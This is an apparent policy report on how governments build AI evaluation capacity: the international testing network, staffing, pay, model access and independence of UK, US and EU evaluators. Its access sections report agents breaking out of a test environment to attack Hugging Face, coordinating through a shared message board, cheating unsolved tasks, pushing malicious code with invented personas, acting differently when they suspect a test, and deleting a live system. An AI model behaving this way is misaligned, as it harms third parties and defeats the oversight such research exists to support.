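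The members have run three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Singapore, Japan and the UK led this test and that Australia contributed researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency. A developer that checks its safeguards mainly in English can easily miss a failure in Korean or Swahili, and the network's members include speakers of both languages.

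The same three countries led the third test, which concerned AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the test's subjects. The EU AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members published the results when they met in Vancouver that month.

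The United States does not appear in the published lists of participants in the second and third tests. Institutes from countries with few or no frontier developers therefore did most of the work, which supports the view that a state can learn to evaluate AI without a leading industry. However, AISI describes the purpose of the tests as refining best practice for testing. Such an exercise trains the testers and exposes flaws in their methods, but it does little to help a minister decide whether a particular new model is safe.

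The network's clearest product so far is a set of shared methods. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it completed its first guide to best practice, written for independent evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable between tests, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and find errors. Members also published their own papers. France's paper advised institutes with little money or time to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then to run quick tests before expensive ones. Canada's paper argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help attackers.

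The network's change of name in December 2025 reflects this narrower role. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation. Dropping "safety" may also have made it easier for the American centre to stay, since the word had already been removed from the centre's own name. The centre hosted the San Diego meeting where members adopted the new name. Two months later NIST (2026) wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The Seoul guide builds on NIST's guidance, so the United States, which has the most developers to protect, has influenced how other members test those developers' models.

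Smaller members can limit that influence by writing part of the guidance themselves, as Singapore has done. The network does not give them access to models, however. British and American testers jointly examined OpenAI's o1 before its release under agreements with the company, and a member without one has to wait until the model is on sale. It can then use the shared methods to start testing at once and compare its results with those of other members.

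## Can governments hire, pay and equip enough experts?

Shared methods help only countries that have people to apply them. Britain built a team of about 90 technical specialists in under two years, and the United States and the EU have struggled to match it despite their much larger economies. Pay explains part of the difference, but slow recruitment, security clearances and nationality rules also matter.

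### Budgets, staff and computing power

The table compares UK AISI and the US centre with the AI safety unit of the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models.

| | Budget | Staff | Computing power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | Priority access to national programmes worth over £1.5 billion | Between September 2025 and July 2026 |
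| US centre | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's total | Not listed | Mid-2026 |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | Not listed separately; the whole Office started with €46.5 million | 36 to just over 40, most with technical backgrounds | Not listed | Mid-2026 |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees in all, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If that total has not changed much, the American centre has at most about 80 people, not all of them technical.

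The £1.5 billion is the value of Britain's public supercomputing programmes. The institute does not own these machines and shares them with other researchers, but its priority access should spare it from waiting when a new model arrives.

Reports differ on how far US funding lags behind the UK's, mainly because of a loan to the US centre. In mid-2026 Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the US centre's. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at about eight times. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, and the centre has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Spread over two years, the loan raises the centre's annual funding to about $15 million.

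At $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million. That is 5.9 times the American centre's budget with the loan and 8.9 times its budget without it, so ABC News's ratio is slightly low at this exchange rate. The 5.9 ratio reflects what the centre can spend now, but the 8.9 ratio is a better guide to what it can rely on after the loan runs out.

The British institute has also been publicly credited with more findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the American centre. Funding may not fully explain the difference, since the centre could have reported some findings privately.

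Congress has considered two increases. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million for the centre, which is double its regular budget but only a third more than it has with the loan. Some members wanted to raise this closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. With $20 million the centre would have less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget, and with $100 million it would have slightly more than UK AISI. In either case, Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

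### The EU unit and the call for 160 staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the Commission's new powers. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament in a written answer that the unit had over 40 people and the whole AI Office over 140, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A New York Times investigation also found about 40, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Vacancies or a different way of counting could easily explain the difference between these counts and Stan's.

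Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supported the Commission. Cybersecurity specialists are well suited to studying an agent that breaks into networks, but the unit also has to assess biological risks and loss of control.

The AI Office has grown steadily, though more slowly than it planned. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put its staff at about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that task. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 employees and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Several months after that deadline, Virkkunen's count was just over 140.

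The Commission has since sought more staff. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 posts, and Fortune (2026) reported an expansion of 38 staff as enforcement began. These figures may overlap. Not every recruit will test models, because the 53 were also meant to help run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI products under supervision.

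In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the unit's staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of the letter, predicted that a team of 36 would mostly respond to complaints and that even half of the proposed 160 would make systematic checks possible. The Pour Demain report that Lawfare described also recommended 160 staff, for supervising general-purpose models rather than for the whole AI Office.

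To reach 160, the unit would need 124 more people, or about 30 a year, plus replacements for anyone who left. The entire AI Office grew by about 55 people in the year and a half after Voss's count, or roughly 37 a year. At its recent pace, the Commission could meet the target only if most new posts went to this unit.

There is no precise way to calculate the right number of staff. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff even though it doesn't have to enforce a law, while the EU unit can use contractors and experts from the scientific panel. The better argument for expansion is that checking developers' claims takes time. An official may need weeks to repeat just one of the hundred tests whose results a developer can submit in an afternoon. Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves.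 They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Pay

In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs paying $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and its staff pay little tax. Technical employees at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million in salary and shares. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other field but could not compete in AI.

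Governments cannot close such a gap. Paying $1 million to each of the EU unit's 36 staff would cost $36 million a year, about two-thirds of the whole AI Office's initial budget. That would leave little for computing, contractors or the Office's other hundred employees. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on how the US government could find experts in a crisis, judged that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. Existing legal limits on pay would probably also make it impossible.

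Some very good people accept lower pay to work for governments. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become UK AISI's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American centre. The EU's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google. A government can therefore build a strong core team on public salaries. Expanding that team to forty or a hundred specialists is harder, especially when candidates have mortgages and offers worth ten times as much.

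Britain has reduced the gap by paying UK AISI's specialists more than typical civil servants. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. These advantages may help explain why at least two members of the EU AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025. One researcher, Friederike Grosse-Holz, moved from UK AISI to the EU AI Office. Such moves shift experts from one public evaluator to another without increasing the total supply.

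Evidence on turnover is otherwise mostly anecdotal. ABC News reported departures from the American centre without saying how many. The centre's leadership has been particularly unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. Public service usually offers more job security than a start-up, which can make up for some of the lower pay, but a researcher considering the American centre would have reason to doubt that security.

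### Months of waiting

Even when a specialist accepts the salary, the application can take months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some applicants to the EU AI Office took other jobs while they waited. Senior posts have been hard to fill too. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* noted that the Office had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit more than 100 days into its setup. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

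The Office can employ only EU citizens, and it faces informal political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface warned that the pool of European AI specialists would be very small even if the Office could offer more jobs. Many prefer working in London, Paris or the United States to working in Brussels. UK AISI, by contrast, can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The EU could widen its pool faster by changing the citizenship rule than by persuading emigrants to return.

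In the United States, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that even the faster routes into government routinely take three to six months. Many of the most sensitive jobs also require a security clearance, which only US citizens can get. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to over a year. Past drug use can disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying. These obstacles are a growing problem as the government moves more of its testing into classified settings.

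People who work for AI companies often own shares or options in them, and federal conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell these if they join the government. Someone joining for years might accept this, but someone needed for three months has much less reason to. The rules can also restrict which jobs they take after they leave. Relaxing the rules would make hiring easier but could weaken the evaluators' independence.

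Agencies also need people who can recognise a good candidate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess AI specialists quickly. Agencies that do not share information may compete for the same few people in a crisis. One experienced technical recruiter could therefore help a small evaluator more than a slightly higher salary scale.

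### How far AI can advance during a hiring round

AI systems keep improving while governments recruit experts. In November 2026 METR, a research group that tests frontier models, reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, an estimate based mostly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

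If this pace continues for *t* months, the length of task grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). For a six-month hiring round:

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

METR found that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If an agency advertised a job when such a model came out and the recruit started work six months later, the best model by then would manage tasks of about 86 hours. If the recruit had to wait a year for a clearance, the increase would be about tenfold.

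A test that is hard for models when an agency advertises a post will therefore probably be much easier for them by the time the post is filled. The agency may do better to recruit continuously than to design a team around this year's tests. Longer tasks also make tests more expensive, because the agency may have to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison with the models. An 86-hour task takes one person more than two working weeks.

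The calculation doesn't mean that models become 3.2 times as dangerous in six months, or that a government needs 3.2 times as many evaluators. A model can get much better at writing software without learning to make a biological weapon, and it still fails half the time on tasks of the measured length. The recruit's knowledge doesn't go out of date at the same rate either, because someone who joins from a frontier developer will have worked with the newer models during the wait and will probably know more about them than the agency's existing staff. The trend could also slow down or speed up.

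### Special pay and secondments

Special pay scales, which the Great American AI Act would have allowed at the US centre, are the most direct remedy, but they would achieve little without a larger budget. With $15 million, the centre could employ 50 specialists at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing or other salaries. With $100 million, it could employ 100 specialists at the same salary and have $70 million left. The best company offers are far above $300,000, but that might be enough for someone who already wanted the job.

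Secondments let a government borrow experts whose employers continue to pay part of their salaries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examined three ways of bringing outsiders into American agencies for short periods:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies share the cost with universities, nonprofits and some other organisations, but not with companies. This excludes the frontier developers, which have much of the relevant expertise.
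- Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants, but those people cannot do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A, an exception to the usual hiring process, allows a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost, so a researcher from industry might have to take a very large pay cut.

The Institute suggested extending the first route to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. This could give evaluators the most current knowledge, but it would put a developer's employee inside the body that tests the developer's products. Secondments from universities and nonprofits avoid much of that problem. They are probably the best immediate source of specialists in biology and cybersecurity, who can judge a model's answers without ever having trained a model.

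### A reserve corps and the US Tech Force

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. In a crisis, the government could call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute suggests placing the corps in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST.

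A reserve would remove most of the delay in an emergency. If another AI agent escaped from its developer and attacked a hospital, a government with a reserve could put vetted specialists to work on the problem within days. Without one, vetting them might take months. The government would pay for training and administration every year, but it would not have to employ hundreds of experts full-time at company rates.

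But the people a government most needs may be busy. If an OpenAI model carried out an attack, OpenAI would want its best researchers to work on its own response, and other developers would be checking their systems for the same fault. The report acknowledges that employers may resist lending staff when they need them most. Recruiting from many universities, nonprofits and companies would reduce this risk. Barring reservists from investigating their own employer would also reduce it, but would sometimes exclude the people who know the model best.

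Contracts could provide some of the same help. An agency can agree terms with a research organisation in advance and pay its experts a retainer to be available immediately. This avoids parts of the federal hiring process, but the agency still needs time to set up the contract and needs staff who can judge the contractors' work. A reserve or a retainer does little for routine testing. If nobody in the government regularly examines models, it may not know when to call for help.

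The US Tech Force addresses a different shortage by seeking technologists, mainly early in their careers, for two-year terms in federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, announced the programme in December 2025. It planned to hire about 1,000 people, with expected salaries of about $150,000 to $200,000. That is more than the EU AI Office offered, and it might attract good software engineers who want experience in government.

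However, most of Tech Force's work concerns the government's own technology, and few people at the start of their careers have helped train a frontier model. Tech Force engineers could build testing software, run evaluations under supervision or fix the vulnerabilities that new models find in federal systems. If 50 of the 1,000 joined the US centre, its staff would grow from perhaps 80 people to about 130. Experienced evaluators would have to train them, and the centre would lose them after two years unless it could offer permanent jobs.

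### Using AI to test AI

Evaluators can also get more done with the same staff by giving some of their work to AI. Models can write test problems, set up simulated networks, attempt the tasks and mark the answers. The agent that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges for less than $20 shows how cheap this can be. But it could not fully replace the trial with human novices, because it did not show what a novice would do with the tool.

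Evaluators may soon need to use AI to check test records. UK AISI's test The Last Ones allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or about 75 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read them, or more than two years of full-time work. Much of the text is likely to be repetition or computer output, but even a tenth of it would take one reader about three months. An AI system could search the whole record for signs of cheating and pick out the passages that a specialist should examine.

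The AI doing the checking may be unreliable too. A model that marks other models' work might cheat, as models did in UK AISI's cyber tests, or miss a kind of deception its own training had encouraged. Using a model from another developer to do the marking would help, but models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems. Evaluators would therefore need to mark a random sample themselves, including some tests the AI had judged sound, and repeat the important tests from scratch.

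## Do evaluators get access by trust or by law?

Evaluators also need access to the models and records they want to examine, and so far they have got it mostly through trust. UK AISI has tested unreleased models with developers' consent for almost three years, while the EU AI Office had not publicly used its power to test a model by early December 2026. Consent has worked less well for models that companies never release and for investigating accidents.

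### Six kinds of access

| Access to | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats an ordinary customer, including what it refuses to do | Whether a refusal covers up a dangerous skill |
| A version with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who defeated its protections | How well those protections work |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it cheated, or suspected a test | Anything that influenced the model but that it did not write down |
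| The weights, or parameters | How the model works inside, and whether further training strips out its safeguards | How the company uses the model |
| Training records | When a bad habit appeared, and whether training rewarded it | How the finished model will behave in new situations |
| Models used only inside the company | What the developer can really do, months before the public sees it | What the next model will be able to do |

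Most outsiders have access only to the public interface. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. They concluded that outsiders could do part of this work without developers' help, for instance by collecting conversations that users post online. But many of the most revealing traces are in private records, such as companies' logs of how their models run. Public information alone could not reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

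A model's written reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets an action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces an extract in which an agent noted that its attack on another company was arguably unauthorised, and then carried on. Someone who saw only the attack might have thought the agent had misunderstood its task.

An evaluator with access to the weights can also test how well a safeguard would survive changes made by other people. In October 2026, AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The omission worked, but further training might undo it. An evaluator who could only query the models could not have run that test.

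The date of access matters too, because developers keep training a model after they first share it. When AISI received a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier version, which had the same name, would have underestimated the newer one.

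### What developers have agreed to

AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. The table compares AISI's published work and partnerships with the US centre's agreements, which Axios reported.

| Developer | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, and an early version of Opus 4.5 in 2025 | Joined the 2024 test; agreement since 2024 |
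| OpenAI | Tested o1 before release in 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 | Joined the o1 test; agreement since 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Expanded its partnership in December 2025 | Agreement since May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Partnership since May 2026 | Agreement since May 2026 |
| xAI | No partnership listed | Agreement since May 2026 |

Some of this access goes well beyond seeing a product before its release. In July 2026 AISI described attacks it had staged on the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents. A company has little commercial reason to let outsiders do this and would probably resist a legal demand for it, so the work is good evidence for the British approach.

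How long testers get with a model is harder to establish. The American order of June 2026 allows agencies up to 30 days with a covered model, if the developer agrees. UK AISI has no guaranteed period. If it had been promised 30 days with a model in September, the 17-day interruption could have used up more than half of them.

Transformer found that developers' documents on recent models credit UK AISI with several discoveries and the American centre with none. These documents are an imperfect measure of either body's work, because the developers decide what to include. Developers can also reuse evaluators' findings. OpenAI attributes its confidence in GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly to internal and external testing, and it checks each new version against jailbreaks that testers found earlier.

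The EU's legal powers had been in force for only four months by December, so it is too early to conclude that they produce fewer tests. They have already led to a formal demand for answers after an accident, which the voluntary agreements did not guarantee. American states have used older powers for the same purpose. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A prosecutor can use a subpoena to obtain documents, but it is a poor way to arrange a technical test, because tests go much better when the developer's engineers help set them up.

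A state could therefore rely on cooperation for routine tests and keep a legal power for when a company refuses, when the state needs accident records, or when another government has interrupted access. The British and European arrangements have not yet run side by side long enough to show whether such a power would make developers share less.

### What UK AISI's access produced

The Zero Energy test shows how much an evaluator can learn from an unreleased model with its safeguards off. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test range, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's figures. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12, and an unrelated fault cut off the other. The newer model also cost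 much less, with a median of about $168 per success against $429. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

That remaining uncertainty matters little here, since an attacker who can afford one attempt at $168 can usually afford several.

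The design of the test limits what the result shows more than the number of runs does. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold. No security team was trying to stop them, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. It also regards the result as a minimum, because the models might have done better with other prompts or more computation.

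AISI's access let it check a claim by the developer. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating. This was an easy case for voluntary access because OpenAI had already announced the unfavorable rating itself. OpenAI published its rating on 17 November and AISI published its results on 1 December, so for two weeks the public had only the company's assessment.

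UK AISI needed less help from developers for its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, since it could download the open ones itself. The comparison used two methods. AISI gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones, a hacking test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then.

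The other method used 70 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty, in subjects such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. Both open models looked closer to the frontier on these short tasks than on a long attack. The long attack is the better guide for an official who wants to know how soon ordinary criminals could run a whole attack with free software.

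AISI updated the comparison on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had become free to download in November. On three new ranges, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged, while the skill available to anyone had risen. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

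### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI models that were taking internal hacking tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release. Even the company, which had every kind of access, was slow to understand what was happening:

- On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which agents went on to use as a message board.
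- On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the software store crash. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing. The leaders who handled the crash did not know what the other team had seen.
- Between 10 and 13 July agents found login details that users had exposed online, and used them to break into Hugging Face.
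- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected, according to Fortune (2026).
- On 19 July an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the attack a day later. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

For five days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know either. No state evaluator discovered the breach. An agreement to test products before release would not have covered this model. A right to inspect training records would have helped only if someone had read the right ones. OpenAI's records contained warning signs for almost eight weeks before the alert.

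OpenAI also found faults in the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that could not solve a task honestly looked for the answer elsewhere, including on other companies' computers. Training may have encouraged this, because some agents had earned rewards for similar cheating.

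### The incident at UK AISI

UK AISI had a similar failure later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. None of the other five models did so in their combined 44 attempts.

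In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases vigilant people had prevented it.

The institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access to find out what a capable attacker could do. It had judged that risk acceptable for older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as though agents could complete the task only by breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the institute noticed the activity on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.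 Once alerted, staff stopped every run within about an hour.

A private evaluator made a similar error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet access when they did. A government that hires contractors to test models therefore has to check the contractors' test environments as well as their results.

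These incidents suggest that more access does not always make the public safer. When a developer hands over a model without safeguards, the tester has to do much of the work of containing it. A legal right to the model does not give the tester a secure laboratory. If the EU AI Office demanded such a model now, it would need the same network controls and live monitoring that UK AISI had to add after its accident. A unit of about 40 people would have to provide them or find a contractor who could.

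Anthropic's case is also an argument for outside access, because preparing to share records with an outside evaluator helped the company find a break-in it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for the evaluator, METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automated first check flagged 9.2 million of these for an AI model to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

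### Models that notice the test

An evaluator with excellent access may still learn little if the model behaves differently when tested, and hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an OpenClaw agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

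A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make the evaluator too optimistic. It might also behave worse because it assumes that no real person can get hurt, and a developer could then dismiss an alarming result as role-play.

UK AISI investigated the second possibility after its accident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model had written that none of it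 was real.

This advice matters for other tests too. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That result would be easy to dismiss if the behaviour were fully excused by a belief that the targets were simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations that studied them disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. More access would help to settle the dispute. An evaluator could read the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, though Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons, so such text should not be taken at face value. The evaluator could also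 compare the tests with records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but only the developer has those records.

Some failures appear only in ordinary use. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that received a routine repair job in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild a live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Few pre-release tests would include that company's particular software and staff.

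### Models and research inside the companies

Tests before release also miss models that companies never release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Since that attack, OpenAI has required models to pass an alignment check before staff can use them, but the company runs the check itself. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models at this stage.

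Internal models matter more as companies use them to do AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter to the US government. They believed their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would carry serious risks. They asked the government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

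The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found in a report that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims, though IFP thought the one about automation had some support. It considered the risks plausible but hard to measure, and wanted governments to prepare before deciding whether to slow anything down.

Outsiders could not easily settle the question. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had put AI progress on a faster path, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's later estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time supports the employees' view more than does the seven-month figure IFP used. But even from METR's estimate, outsiders can learn little about how much research a company has handed over to AI, or how much better its internal models are than its products.

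IFP wants companies to publish figures that would answer those questions. The figures would cover changes in the number of human researchers and in the use of AI in research, how often people review the AI's work, how companies divide their computing power, and how internal models score compared with public ones. IFP argues that the leading companies in the US and China already know much of the general science, so publishing it would do little harm. It thinks the public interest in details about a particular company outweighs commercial secrecy, except for real breakthroughs.

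However, IFP would let companies decide whether to publish these figures. It would use law for a narrower set of subjects: how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents occur, what rules they train their models to follow, and how they treat whistleblowers. This division protects trade secrets, but it has the same weakness as voluntary testing. A company that was far ahead, or that had stopped reviewing its AI's work, would have the strongest reason to publish nothing.

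Existing laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP found that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use, and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover incidents in which an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research.

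Confidential reports would be a reasonable compromise for figures that companies do not want to publish. IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, and a state evaluator could use it to choose which internal models to examine first. The evaluator would still need a way to check the figures, because a company that reports its own automation can decide what counts as human review. IFP proposes stationing the US centre's staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and internal models for themselves. It also proposes giving the centre at least $84 million a year, more than five times its 2026 funding.

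## Can evaluators stay independent of companies and ministers?

IFP's plan to station public evaluators inside frontier companies would let them see more, but they would also work every day alongside the people they are supposed to check. Companies can capture an evaluation body gradually, without anyone giving an order. Politicians can act more directly, by dismissing its head or telling it what to publish. The clearest recent examples of such political interference come from the American centre in 2026.

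### How companies can influence an evaluator

Voluntary access gives companies influence over evaluators even if they never threaten to withdraw it. An evaluator about to publish a harsh finding may wonder whether the company will share its next model as early as the last one. The evaluator might only soften a summary or decide not to propose a study, which outsiders would struggle to detect. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra. This counts against the worst fears, but the public can see only the findings that the institute chose to publish.

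Companies also hold most of the information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, most of whom work for dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. It argues that fast innovation, a large knowledge gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources each make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all three.

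Companies can undermine an evaluator's independence as effectively by giving it too much information as by giving it too little. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for the way companies can gain control over an agency's decisions by flooding it with material. The EU's safety unit, which has about 40 people, would be vulnerable to a developer that answered a request with thousands of pages of test logs.

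The best-known study of AI companies' influence on policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, who interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The interviews recorded what experts had noticed and did not measure how far companies had changed any decision. They also took place before the American centre changed its name and purpose.

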